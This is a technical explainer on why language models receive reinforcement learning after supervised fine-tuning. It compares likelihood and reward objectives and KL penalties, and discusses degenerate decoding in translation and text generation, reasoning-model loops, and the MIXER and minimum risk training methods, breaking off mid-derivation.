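# Why language models are trained with reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning

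## How supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each train a language model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, and developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, the network learns to predict how documents in a very large collection continue. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adjusts the pretrained model on example prompts with reference answers. In most recent systems, reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model writes its own answers, and the training procedure adjusts it according to a score for each one. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a common current order as SFT, then RL on answers that a program can check, then distillation from teacher models.

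SFT needs only a file of good answers, while RL also needs a way to score answers and requires the model to generate new text throughout training, which makes it slow and expensive. Developers use RL anyway because the resulting models are better, though it is less clear why. The *RLHF Book*, an online textbook on training language models with human feedback, says that the literature does not explain some of the gains. Any explanation has to start with what each method optimises.

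### Tokens, pretraining and SFT

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, called the prefix, the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end.

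Pretraining alone produces a model that continues documents rather than one that answers questions. The *RLHF Book* compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, some calendar entries and a definition of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through supervised fine-tuning and later stages, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

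SFT uses the same loss as pretraining. The data are different, and developers leave the prompt tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions. They also take smaller steps: the open model OLMo 2 had a peak learning rate of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT. For a prompt x and a reference answer y made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

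Here π is the model, which researchers call the policy when they treat it as a rule that gives a probability to every possible answer. Each term is near zero when the model gives the reference token a probability near one, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Lowering the sum is called likelihood training, minimising cross-entropy, or minimising negative log-likelihood.

Accounts of the two methods often say that SFT works on single tokens and RL on whole answers. The sum does run over tokens, but the model builds an answer one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and therefore

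L = −log π(y | x)

The SFT loss is computed token by token, but its sum over an answer is the negative log-probability of the whole answer. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has probability 0.36, and the three token losses add up to −log 0.36, or about 1.02. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) writes the SFT objective directly in the whole-answer form and mentions only in a footnote that it is ordinary token-level cross-entropy. The fact that the loss is computed per token therefore cannot be the only objection to it.

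### What the loss fixes in advance

Likelihood training fixes in advance where the prefixes come from, how heavily departures from the reference are penalized, and whose writing the model should match.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each token from the tokens that precede it in the training data. For example, it predicts the fortieth token of an answer from thirty-nine tokens that somebody else wrote, even if it would have made a mistake at the fifth. When the model is used, it has to continue its own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and it was an early argument for RL in machine translation.

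The supervised fine-tuning loss depends only on the probability the model gives the reference answer, not on how it divides the rest among other answers. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property local. They call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a 1979 proof that the logarithmic score is, up to rescaling, the only rule that is both local and proper.

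For example, suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the reference answer is "Canberra". Two models both assign "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 but distribute the remaining 0.1 differently. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one earns 0.

| Where the other 0.1 goes | SFT loss | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.105 nats | 0.9 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.105 nats | 1.0 |

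(A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms; −log 0.9 is 0.105.) The two models have the same loss, even though one misinforms a tenth of its users and the other misinforms none. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) write in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* that under this objective "all negative outputs are equally wrong".

Li and colleagues write the gradient of each token's loss with respect to the logits as π − e, where e is 1 for the reference token and 0 for all others. A training step therefore raises the reference token's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. If one treats each complete answer in the example as a single option with its own logit, the step is +0.1 for "Canberra" and −0.1 for the alternative in both models, so SFT lowers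 the logit of a correct alternative as much as that of a false one.

A non-local score has the same problem. The Brier score, which adds up squared errors over all options, is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 for both models. It can't separate them by harm because probabilities alone contain no information about which departures do harm.

The best defence of SFT is also that its loss is a proper scoring rule. Given many answers to the same question, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies with which the writers gave them. If a tenth of the writers wrote "The capital is Canberra", a model with enough capacity would learn to write it a tenth of the time, and if none wrote "Sydney", further training would drive the probability of "Sydney" towards zero. Both complaints in the example would then disappear. In practice, many prompts come with a single answer, and finite models trained for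 a finite time always misplace some probability. SFT also reproduces the writers' mistakes. If a tenth of them wrote "Sydney", the best possible SFT model would also write "Sydney" a tenth of the time, and more data of the same kind would only bring the model closer to that frequency.

Loss and accuracy can diverge in real training too, and SFT sometimes works better than the loss indicates. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on physics solutions that a larger model had written. The loss showed signs of overtraining from about step 100, but accuracy on held-out problems rose from 44.6% to 58.4% over the rest of the run. Stopping at those first signs would have lost most of the benefit, although this is only one experiment on a small model.

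### The RL objective and its gradient

RL does away with the reference answer as a target. It needs a reward r(x, y), a number that says how good the whole answer y is. A program that checks the result of a sum can supply it, or a reward model, which is a second network trained on human or machine judgements. In the general theory, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, an agent takes many actions in an environment and its policy should maximise the expected sum of rewards along the way. The language-model version is usually much simpler. The prompt is the situation, the complete answer is the action, and one reward arrives at the end. The objective is

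J = E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from π(· | x)

or, written out for one prompt, J = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y), where the sum runs over every possible answer. No computer can evaluate that sum, and the reward usually has no derivative: nobody can differentiate a program that returns "correct" or "incorrect". A short piece of algebra removes both obstacles. The reward of a given answer does not depend on the model's parameters, so the gradient falls only on the probabilities:

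∇J = Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y | x)

By the chain rule, ∇log π equals ∇π divided by π, so π ∇log π can take the place of ∇π:

∇J = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)]

The right-hand side is an average over answers that the model writes, so it can be estimated by sampling. The procedure draws N answers, scores them, multiplies each answer's ∇log π by its reward and takes the mean. This method, REINFORCE, dates from 1992 and underlies most of the reinforcement learning algorithms now used on language models.

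The estimate is noisy, and the standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b from every reward. Doing so leaves the expected gradient unchanged: the probabilities of all answers always sum to one, so the average of ∇log π over the model's own answers is zero. If b is the average reward, answers that beat the average get a positive weight and the rest a negative one. The two training directions then look like this:

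SFT: ∇log π(y | x), with y from the dataset

RL: (r(x, y) − b) ∇log π(y | x), with y from the model

SFT and RL both use the same vector, ∇log π, which is a sum over tokens. They differ in where the text comes from and how they weight it. In SFT, a person or another model wrote the text. In RL, the model wrote it in its current state, which makes it on-policy data. SFT gives every answer a weight of 1 regardless of quality, while the RL weight depends on the reward and can be negative. RL can therefore directly lower the probability of a bad answer the model has produced, whereas SFT lowers it only as a side effect of raising the probability of the reference answer.

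In the Canberra example, the model that sometimes writes "Sydney" has an average reward of 0.9, so each sampled "Canberra" gets a weight of +0.1 and each sampled "Sydney" gets −0.9. The other model's answers all get a reward of 1, so the average is 1 and every weight is zero. RL therefore doesn't change that model, while SFT would keep making its longer correct answer less likely.

The same formula explains why RL comes after SFT and seldom replaces it. A model that never samples a correct answer always gets a reward of zero, so the estimated gradient is also zero. SFT doesn't have this problem, because even a reference token with a probability of one in a million gets nearly the largest push the loss can give. Norouzi and colleagues observed in 2016 that all previous attempts to optimise a reward directly on tasks of this kind had started from a model that was already competent after likelihood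 training.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm now common in training on mathematics, samples a group of answers to one prompt. It computes each answer's weight by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 8 of 32 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Woodward and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the correct answers then contribute ordinary SFT terms, with the model's own correct answers in place of expert solutions, and the wrong answers contribute the same kind of terms with the sign reversed.

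### How far SFT is already a kind of RL

Because of this resemblance, several groups describe SFT as a special case of RL. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, places both in one scheme in which methods differ by data source, reward function and gradient coefficient. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) treats SFT as RL on another policy's text with a constant weight of 1. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrites SFT as RL in which the model samples its own answers and gets a reward of 1 only for reproducing the reference exactly, multiplied by 1/π(y | x). The model samples the reference with probability π(y | x), so the factor cancels that probability and leaves the SFT gradient. This exact-match reward has the Canberra problem, since "The capital is Canberra" gets the same zero as "Sydney".

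Wu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the factor 1/π, which is very large when the model gives the reference a low probability. Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the model already gives that token. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on 100,000 worked solutions. Plain SFT raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 15.9% to 18.0%. Dynamic fine-tuning raised it to 31.6% without sampling or a reward model. On one of the five, Olympiad Bench, plain SFT lowered accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, while dynamic fine-tuning raised it to 27.1%.

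These are large gains for a one-line change, and they are evidence against any claim that only RL can repair SFT. The diagnosis is less convincing than the result. Because 1/π cancels in the average, the gradient on a reference token's logit has a magnitude of one minus the token's probability, which never exceeds 1. Reweighting shrinks this gradient most for the least probable tokens. For a token with a probability of 0.01, it falls from 0.99 to about 0.01. This protects what a model can already do but slows its learning of unfamiliar material. That is consistent with the much smaller gains of LLaMA-3.2-3B, which began at 1.2% and reached 3.2% with SFT and 4.7% with the new weights. Li and colleagues add that an improbable reference token may be either noise or the most useful part of the example, and that SFT treats both the same way. They also note that no non-negative weight can reverse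 the direction of a demonstrated token's gradient.

The objectives also differ in the logarithm, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates its effect. Suppose rewards are simply right or wrong, and let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly, in any wording. RL maximises the average of p. Maximising the average of log p instead is likelihood training with "any correct answer" in place of one reference string. This multiplies each question's gradient by 1/p, so a question the model gets right 1% of the time counts 100 times as much as under RL, while one it gets right 90% of the time counts only 1.1 times as much. To approximate this, the method divides by the number of correct samples, where REINFORCE divides by the number of all samples. On mathematical problems, it needed up to 20 times less sampling at test time than GRPO for comparable results.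 If that result holds more widely, RL is useful not because it drops the logarithm but, more likely, because it uses sampling and gives credit for every correct answer.

### The KL penalty and the two directions of divergence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, if the RL objective is taken literally, the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, or on several answers if they tie. This would be true even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration. They list reports of lost fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

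The usual protection is a penalty on distance from the SFT model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions p and q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, and exchanging p and q generally changes its value. With a coefficient β for the strength of the penalty, the objective becomes E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_SFT). Its optimum has a closed form:

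π(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If q denotes this distribution, the penalised objective equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ q). Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π equals q.

Suppose the SFT model answers a question wrongly 10% of the time, correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and β is 0.5. Before normalisation, the correct answers' probability is multiplied by exp(2), or 7.39, giving them a weight of 0.9 × 7.39 = 6.65, against 0.1 for wrong answers. The new error rate is therefore 0.1/6.75, about 1.5%. With β = 2 it would be 6.3%, and with β = 0.1 about five in a million. At β = 0.5, the optimum keeps some errors because removing them all would increase the penalty for moving away from the SFT model by more than it would increase the reward. The objective is 0.955 at a 1.5% error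 rate and 0.947 at zero.

Two correct answers with the same reward also keep their relative frequencies, so RL preserves the SFT model's variety among equally good answers. But an answer that the SFT model almost never gives stays rare, because multiplying a probability of one in a billion by 7.39 still leaves it tiny. When the penalty is strong, RL can therefore make an answer common only if the SFT model already gives it fairly often.

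The *RLHF Book* reports that many developers now switch off the penalty when they train models to reason, and Woodward and colleagues did the same in their physics experiments. Without the penalty, the closed form no longer describes the result of training. Limits on the size of each update and the length of the run restrain the model instead.

SFT minimises KL(authors ‖ π), which researchers call the forward direction because the target distribution comes first. RL with a penalty minimises KL(π ‖ q), the reverse direction, where the target q is the SFT model reweighted by reward. Without a penalty or some similar term, RL only maximises reward and does not minimise a divergence.

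The direction of the KL divergence matters only when a model cannot match its target perfectly, because it then determines which errors are penalized most. Suppose the target gives two good answers 49.5% probability each and a bad one 1%. A spread-out model writes each good answer 30% of the time and the bad one 40%, while a narrow model writes one good answer 98% of the time and the other two answers 1% each. Forward KL is 0.46 for the spread-out model and 1.59 for the narrow one, so likelihood training favors the spread-out model despite its frequent bad answers. Reverse KL is 1.18 for the spread-out model and 0.63 for the narrow one, so it favors the narrow model. Forward KL penalizes a model for missing answers the target contains, while reverse KL penalizes it for writing answers the target makes improbable.

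Korbak and colleagues argue that the training method that works should not be called RL. They say that maximising reward without a penalty degrades the model, while a method that minimises a forward divergence to a similar reward-based target does about as well as penalised RL without being RL. Reasoning models trained without a penalty have since weakened the first claim, at least where a program checks the answers. The second is harder to dismiss, because likelihood training can incorporate a reward. In 2016, Norouzi and colleagues altered reference sentences at random, with small alterations more likely than large ones, and trained on the altered versions in the ordinary way. Speech recognition and translation both improved over plain likelihood training, although the system rarely saw an original reference. Their reward was closeness to the reference, counted in edits, and it is easy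 to generate sentences a given number of edits away from a known one. Nobody has a comparable method for generating correct proofs or helpful replies from scratch, so the practical course for those rewards is to let the model write and then score its output.

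## Translations and stories where the most probable text is bad

Around 2019, several groups found that the most probable text from translation and story-writing models was often empty or repetitive, even though likelihood training raises the probability of good answers. Sampling randomly from the same models avoids some of these failures but introduces others.

### Empty translations

A translation program cannot compare every possible output. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words, there are more possible translations of up to twenty words than atoms in the observable universe. Most programs used beam search, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only the n most probable partial translations at each step. When n = 1, this is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Beam search can miss the most probable translation, so a bad result might come from either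 the search or the model.

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) separated search errors from model errors by using a search that always finds the most probable translation. The program first runs beam search and records the probability of the result. It then explores all continuations, abandoning a partial translation once its probability falls below that of the best complete translation so far. This never discards the most probable translation, because each added token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Stahlberg and Byrne translated 2,169 English sentences into German and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

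| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, n = 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, and this was almost always true for sentences longer than 40 tokens. With a stronger model, built for a translation competition, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences. The ordinary system worked only because of what Stahlberg and Byrne call "just the right amount of beam search errors".

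Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, repeated the search on a Chinese–English model and found that the most probable translation was empty for 57.7% of sentences. One was a headline about a bombing in Thailand. The model gave the empty translation a log-probability of −7.91, or about 1 in 2,700. The most probable twelve-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had −9.60, or about 1 in 15,000. Sampling from this model would rarely produce the empty translation. The search returns it because the good translations divide their probability among many wordings, leaving each one less probable than the single empty output.

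Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model would give its highest probability to bad text. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and ten bad texts together make up a fraction ε of the training data. Each bad text then has probability ε/10 and each good one about 1/2¹⁰⁰, so the bad texts become the most probable once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. One bad text in a trillion is far above that threshold, though only one in a trillion samples from the model would be bad. A model whose most probable output is empty may therefore still fit its data well. When they used exact search to find the most probable translation of a fixed length, up to twelve tokens, the results were nearly always fluent if the length was sufficient.

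They also searched LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model from 2023, and found that its most probable reply was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned on complete replies, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. Supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced the problem without any RL, although Alpaca's most probable reply to another 46 instructions was a placeholder for "no output".

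### Repetition and the likelihood trap

A source sentence leaves a translator little freedom, whereas open-ended writing has many acceptable continuations. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) studied open-ended writing by having GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens. The paper measured how probable the continuations were under the model using perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, or equivalently the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

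| Text | Perplexity | Mean token probability | Ends in a repeating phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 8.1% | 0.28% |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 67% | 73.66% |
| Beam search, n = 16 | 1.48 | 68% | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the model's probabilities | 22.73 | 4.4% | 0.22% |

Beam search succeeded in finding probable text, about eight times as probable per token as human writing, but the text was poor. Given a news story about English-speaking unicorns, a search with n = 32 produced the name of a Mexican university over and over. Each time a phrase recurred, the model gave a higher probability to it recurring again. With n at 64 or more, the model ended the text immediately, much as the translation models had.

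Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human text isn't the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious. Part of the effect is purely statistical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet almost every real sequence has around 60. Writing similarly contains occasional unexpected words, and a search for the most probable text removes nearly all of them.

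Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, tested when more probable text stops being better. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations by GPT-2, each 30 tokens long. Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09, an average token probability of about 14%, and then fell. They call this decline the likelihood trap. In one example, a reasonable continuation of an article about the Atlanta Falcons had a log-probability of −74, while one that copied the prompt had −14. Each point on their curve averages only five sentences, so the exact peak is uncertain. Fewer than 0.5% of the model's samples were more probable than the peak, so sampling rarely produces text in the range where ratings fall, but searching for the most probable text leads there.

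### How noise can hide in a good likelihood

Sampling from a model can also produce bad text. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) presents an argument, which it credits to van den Oord and Dambre, that a model can have an excellent likelihood and still produce terrible samples. The paper is about images, but the argument applies equally to text.

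Let p be a model that writes good answers and q one that writes noise, and combine them:

m(y) = 0.01 p(y) + 0.99 q(y)

Anyone who samples from m gets noise 99% of the time. But q(y) is never negative, so m(y) is at least 0.01 p(y), and therefore

−log m(y) ≤ −log p(y) + log 100

The logarithm of 100 is 4.61 nats. If p has a loss of 500 nats on a 500-token answer, m has a loss of at most 504.61 nats, an increase of under 1%. The maximum increase is the same at any length, so it matters less for longer answers.

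Following the loss token by token shows why. Suppose q draws uniformly from 50,000 tokens, and p gives each reference token a probability of 0.37, a loss of one nat. Before the first token, the odds are 99 to 1 that an answer comes from the noise branch. The first reference token is about 18,000 times as probable under p as under q, which changes the odds to 186 to 1 in favor of the good branch. The model's loss therefore exceeds p's by 4.60 nats on the first token, about 0.005 on the second, and almost nothing on the other 498. This is an extreme case of exposure bias. In training, the reference prefix puts the model almost certainly in the good branch from the second token on, but in use the model starts in the noise branch 99 times out of 100, and its own output then keeps it there.

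The bound holds for any q, including a model that writes fluent falsehoods. More of the reference might then be needed to rule out the bad branch, but the total drop in log-likelihood would still be at most 4.61 nats. The opposite failure is also possible, since a lookup table of training images produces perfect-looking pictures but has a very poor likelihood on new ones. Theis and colleagues conclude that likelihood and how samples look are largely independent for high-dimensional data.

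This argument is limited, because a model that fitted the data exactly would produce samples as good as the data. If all the reference answers are good and the model's average loss is δ nats per answer above the lowest possible value, the model must write good answers at least e^(−δ) of the time. This lower bound is about 1% for δ = 4.61 and 90% for δ = 0.1. The bound is hard to use in practice, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on human text. Training would also correct this particular mixture quickly, because every example would push weight towards the good branch. So a low loss does not guarantee good samples, but the argument gives no reason to think that likelihood training actually produces models this bad.

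### What sampling rules can and cannot repair

GPT-2's samples were bad because, at each step, tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens have tiny probabilities that add up. If those probabilities total 1% per step, a 200-token passage has only a 13% chance of containing none of these tokens, and a single one can disrupt all the text after it.

Changing how the program draws tokens fixes much of this without retraining. Temperature divides all logits by a number T before the softmax, so values below 1 favor probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If five tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and p is 0.9, nucleus sampling keeps the first three and rescales them to 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. The set is large when many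 tokens are plausible and small when the next word is nearly certain. With p = 0.95, GPT-2's text had a perplexity of 13.13 and ended in a repeating phrase 0.36% of the time, both close to the figures for human text.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) takes this remedy further by drawing whole answers from a pretrained model in proportion to their probability raised to a power above 1. An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how this differs from low temperature. Suppose an answer can start with A or B, each with probability 0.5. The two complete answers that start with A have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and the two that start with B have 0.25 each. Low temperature leaves the first choice at 50:50. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers raises A's chance to 58%, because A leads to the single most probable answer.

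*Reasoning with Sampling* reports that, without further training or an outside score, its method reaches accuracy similar to RL's when the model gets one attempt at each problem. This is serious evidence that some of what RL adds to reasoning is already in the pretrained model. Sampling this way takes a lot of compute, although *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a method more than ten times faster than the original. The benefit may also depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues had earlier tried a similar rule on GPT-2's open-ended text, with a cutoff to avoid the likelihood trap, and it did worse than every token-by-token rule they tested.

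All these rules start from the model's own probabilities, so they can't correct a model that gives a wrong answer the highest probability. If a model gives "Sydney" 60% and "Canberra" 40% as the capital of Australia, squaring and renormalising the probabilities raises "Sydney" to 69%. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that a very low probability was a good sign that an answer was wrong, but a very high one was weak evidence that it was right. It recommends using probability to discard bad answers rather than maximising it.

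*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) compared two ways of scoring candidates in the same beam search, with n = 4. When the model's own probabilities guided the search, accuracy stayed the same for one model and fell by 5.4 and 3.9 points for two others. When a reward model for reasoning steps guided it, accuracy rose for all three, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. This is good evidence for using a reward, but it doesn't show that the reward has to be used in RL training, because here it only selected among the outputs of a fixed model.

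Sampling rules still matter after RL. With a KL penalty, the ideal policy's log-probability for an answer equals the original model's log-probability plus the reward divided by β, up to a constant. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, note that the ideal policy's log-probability has nearly the same average in any large set of its samples. Sets with a higher average reward must therefore have a lower average log-probability under the original model. The researchers observed this trade-off in open models trained on human preferences, and found that changing the sampling rule changed the balance between reward and probability.

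### Loops in current reasoning models

Conversational and creative systems have largely stopped using beam search, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), but repetition returned with models that write long chains of reasoning. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if some 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperature. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on a larger model's solutions, looped in 30% of its greedy answers, compared with 4% for the larger model. The smaller model's rate was 51% on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest.

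Pipis and colleagues trace part of this looping to how likelihood training handles steps that a model cannot learn. Suppose the training text moves forward 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time, but the model cannot tell which of five next steps is right. It minimizes its loss by giving each of the five a probability of 14% and going back a probability of 30%. Greedy decoding then goes back every time, although the training text usually moves forward. In a small artificial task of this kind, greedy accuracy was 5.48%, well below the 20% expected from guessing. In a variant that trained the model to explore other steps, a temperature of 1 removed most of the looping, but answers were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's, so the researchers call temperature a stopgap.

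Commercial models have a similar weakness. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance on complex reasoning. According to Google's documentation, the later Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores developers' temperature, top-k and nucleus settings.

The evidence on whether RL stops looping is mixed. Pipis and colleagues found that Phi-4-reasoning looped about as often as a version given a little extra RL. In *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), by contrast, 25 steps of GRPO raised the greedy accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a standard mathematics test from 9.4% to 63.4%. A second method in the same paper, which updated only about 40 tokens per step, reached 63.6%. Over a third of its corrections came in the first tenth of the answer, mostly from changed opening tokens that stopped the model from repeating the problem.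 Much of such a gain can come from avoiding a bad start rather than from better mathematics. For a second small model, GRPO added 1.0 to 5.5 points under ordinary scoring. When the experimenters made both the original and the trained model give an answer at the length limit, the difference shrank to between −0.9 and +1.5 points, so most of the apparent improvement had come from finishing in time.

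## Translation and captioning systems trained on their evaluation score

Several years before the studies of empty and repetitive text, researchers began training translation systems directly on their evaluation scores. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) argued for this in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* by identifying two faults of likelihood training.

One fault was exposure bias, a term they introduced. A model that has only seen correct prefixes may respond badly to its own first mistake, and errors can then accumulate through the rest of the sentence. The other fault was that the loss is computed word by word, while researchers judge the finished text. Since the word losses add up to a loss on the whole reference, the actual problem is that the loss ignores how good any other output is, as in the Canberra example.

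Evaluation scores distinguish a nearly correct translation from gibberish. BLEU measures the share of the output's word sequences, up to four words long, that occur in the reference, and it penalizes short outputs. ROUGE-2, common in summarisation, measures the share of the reference's two-word sequences that occur in the output. Neither score has a derivative, so Ranzato and colleagues used REINFORCE.

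### Scheduled sampling

Scheduled sampling, which Ranzato and colleagues call "data as demonstrator", was an existing method that addressed only exposure bias. The training procedure feeds the model only reference words at first, then increasingly often feeds it its own previous word instead. The target, however, is always the next word of the reference, whatever the model has written so far.

Suppose the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so the loss pushes the model towards "I took a walk walk". It would be better to end the sentence there, but there is generally no practical way to compute the best next word after an arbitrary prefix. RL avoids this problem because it needs only a score for the finished sentence, not a target for each word.

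### How MIXER combines likelihood training and RL

Ranzato and colleagues never got RL alone, using REINFORCE on a randomly initialised network, to converge in a reasonable time. Likelihood training greatly narrows the choice of words. On one of their datasets, a good model had a perplexity of 50, while a random one would have a perplexity near 10,000, the size of the vocabulary.

Their algorithm, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), therefore starts with likelihood training and hands each sentence over to RL from the end backwards:

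1. Train the model on the references by likelihood for a number of passes through the data.
2. For a sentence of T words, keep the reference prefix and the likelihood loss for the first T − Δ words, where Δ is usually two or three.
3. Let the model write the remaining Δ words by sampling. Score the complete sentence with BLEU or ROUGE-2 and apply REINFORCE to the sampled words.
4. After several more passes, let the model write the last 2Δ words, then the last 3Δ, and so on until it writes the whole sentence.

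For a ten-word headline with Δ = 2, the model generates two words in the first mixed stage and all ten in the fifth. Each update uses a single sampled sentence, which makes it noisy. To reduce the noise, a small linear model predicts the final reward from the network's internal state at each word, and the algorithm subtracts this prediction from the actual reward as a baseline.

### Separating the two faults

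Ranzato and colleagues tested the method on small recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. The networks wrote headlines from the first sentence of news articles, translated German subtitles of TED talks into English, and captioned photographs. All the outputs below come from greedy decoding.

| Task and score | Likelihood training | Scheduled sampling | Blended inputs | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
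| Summarisation, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
| Translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
| Captioning, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

Scheduled sampling trains on the model's own prefixes but keeps the word-level loss, so its results help separate the two faults. In translation it gained 2.38 points, about 80% of MIXER's 2.99-point gain. In captioning it gained about a quarter as much as MIXER. In summarisation it lowered the score by 0.83 while MIXER raised it by 3.21, so training on the model's own prefixes explains none of that improvement. Translation had the longest outputs, up to 25 words against 15 for the other tasks, which gave errors more room to accumulate.

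The separation is rough. Scheduled sampling has faulty targets, so its results may understate the effect of exposure bias. The "blended inputs" column is evidence against a larger effect. That method gives the network a weighted mixture of its own most probable words at each step, yet translation improved by only 0.03. The method may have failed because a model never receives such mixtures in use, but the result shows that feeding a model its own predictions is not enough.

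Training with MIXER also reduced the need for beam search during generation. On two of the three tasks, MIXER with greedy decoding scored higher than the other methods did with beam search. Greedy decoding was also at least ten times faster than beam search with n = 10.

The choice of score mattered as much as the method. When Ranzato and colleagues trained the headline model on ROUGE-2, its BLEU score was 5.80, compared with 8.16 for plain likelihood training. Training on BLEU raised BLEU to 9.32 and ROUGE-2 to 15.1. A likely reason is that ROUGE-2 measures only how much of the reference the output recovers, so a model can add words without penalty, while BLEU penalizes words that don't match the reference.

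### Minimum risk training

A month after MIXER, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought an older method from statistical translation to neural networks. The risk is the average loss over the model's own possible translations:

R = Σ P(y | x) Δ(y, y*)

Here y* is the reference and Δ(y, y*) is a loss such as the negative of BLEU (unrelated to MIXER's Δ). Minimising this risk is the same as maximising expected reward. In their example, three candidate translations have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Shifting probability towards the best candidate, so that the probabilities become 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, lowers the risk to −0.83.

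The full sum is out of reach, so the method samples up to about 100 translations, discards duplicates, adds the reference and treats this set S as if it contained every possible output. Within the set, each candidate gets the weight

Q(y) = P(y | x)^α / Σ P(y′ | x)^α

where the sum runs over S and α controls how evenly the weights spread. If r is the reward and r̄ its average under Q, the training step works out as

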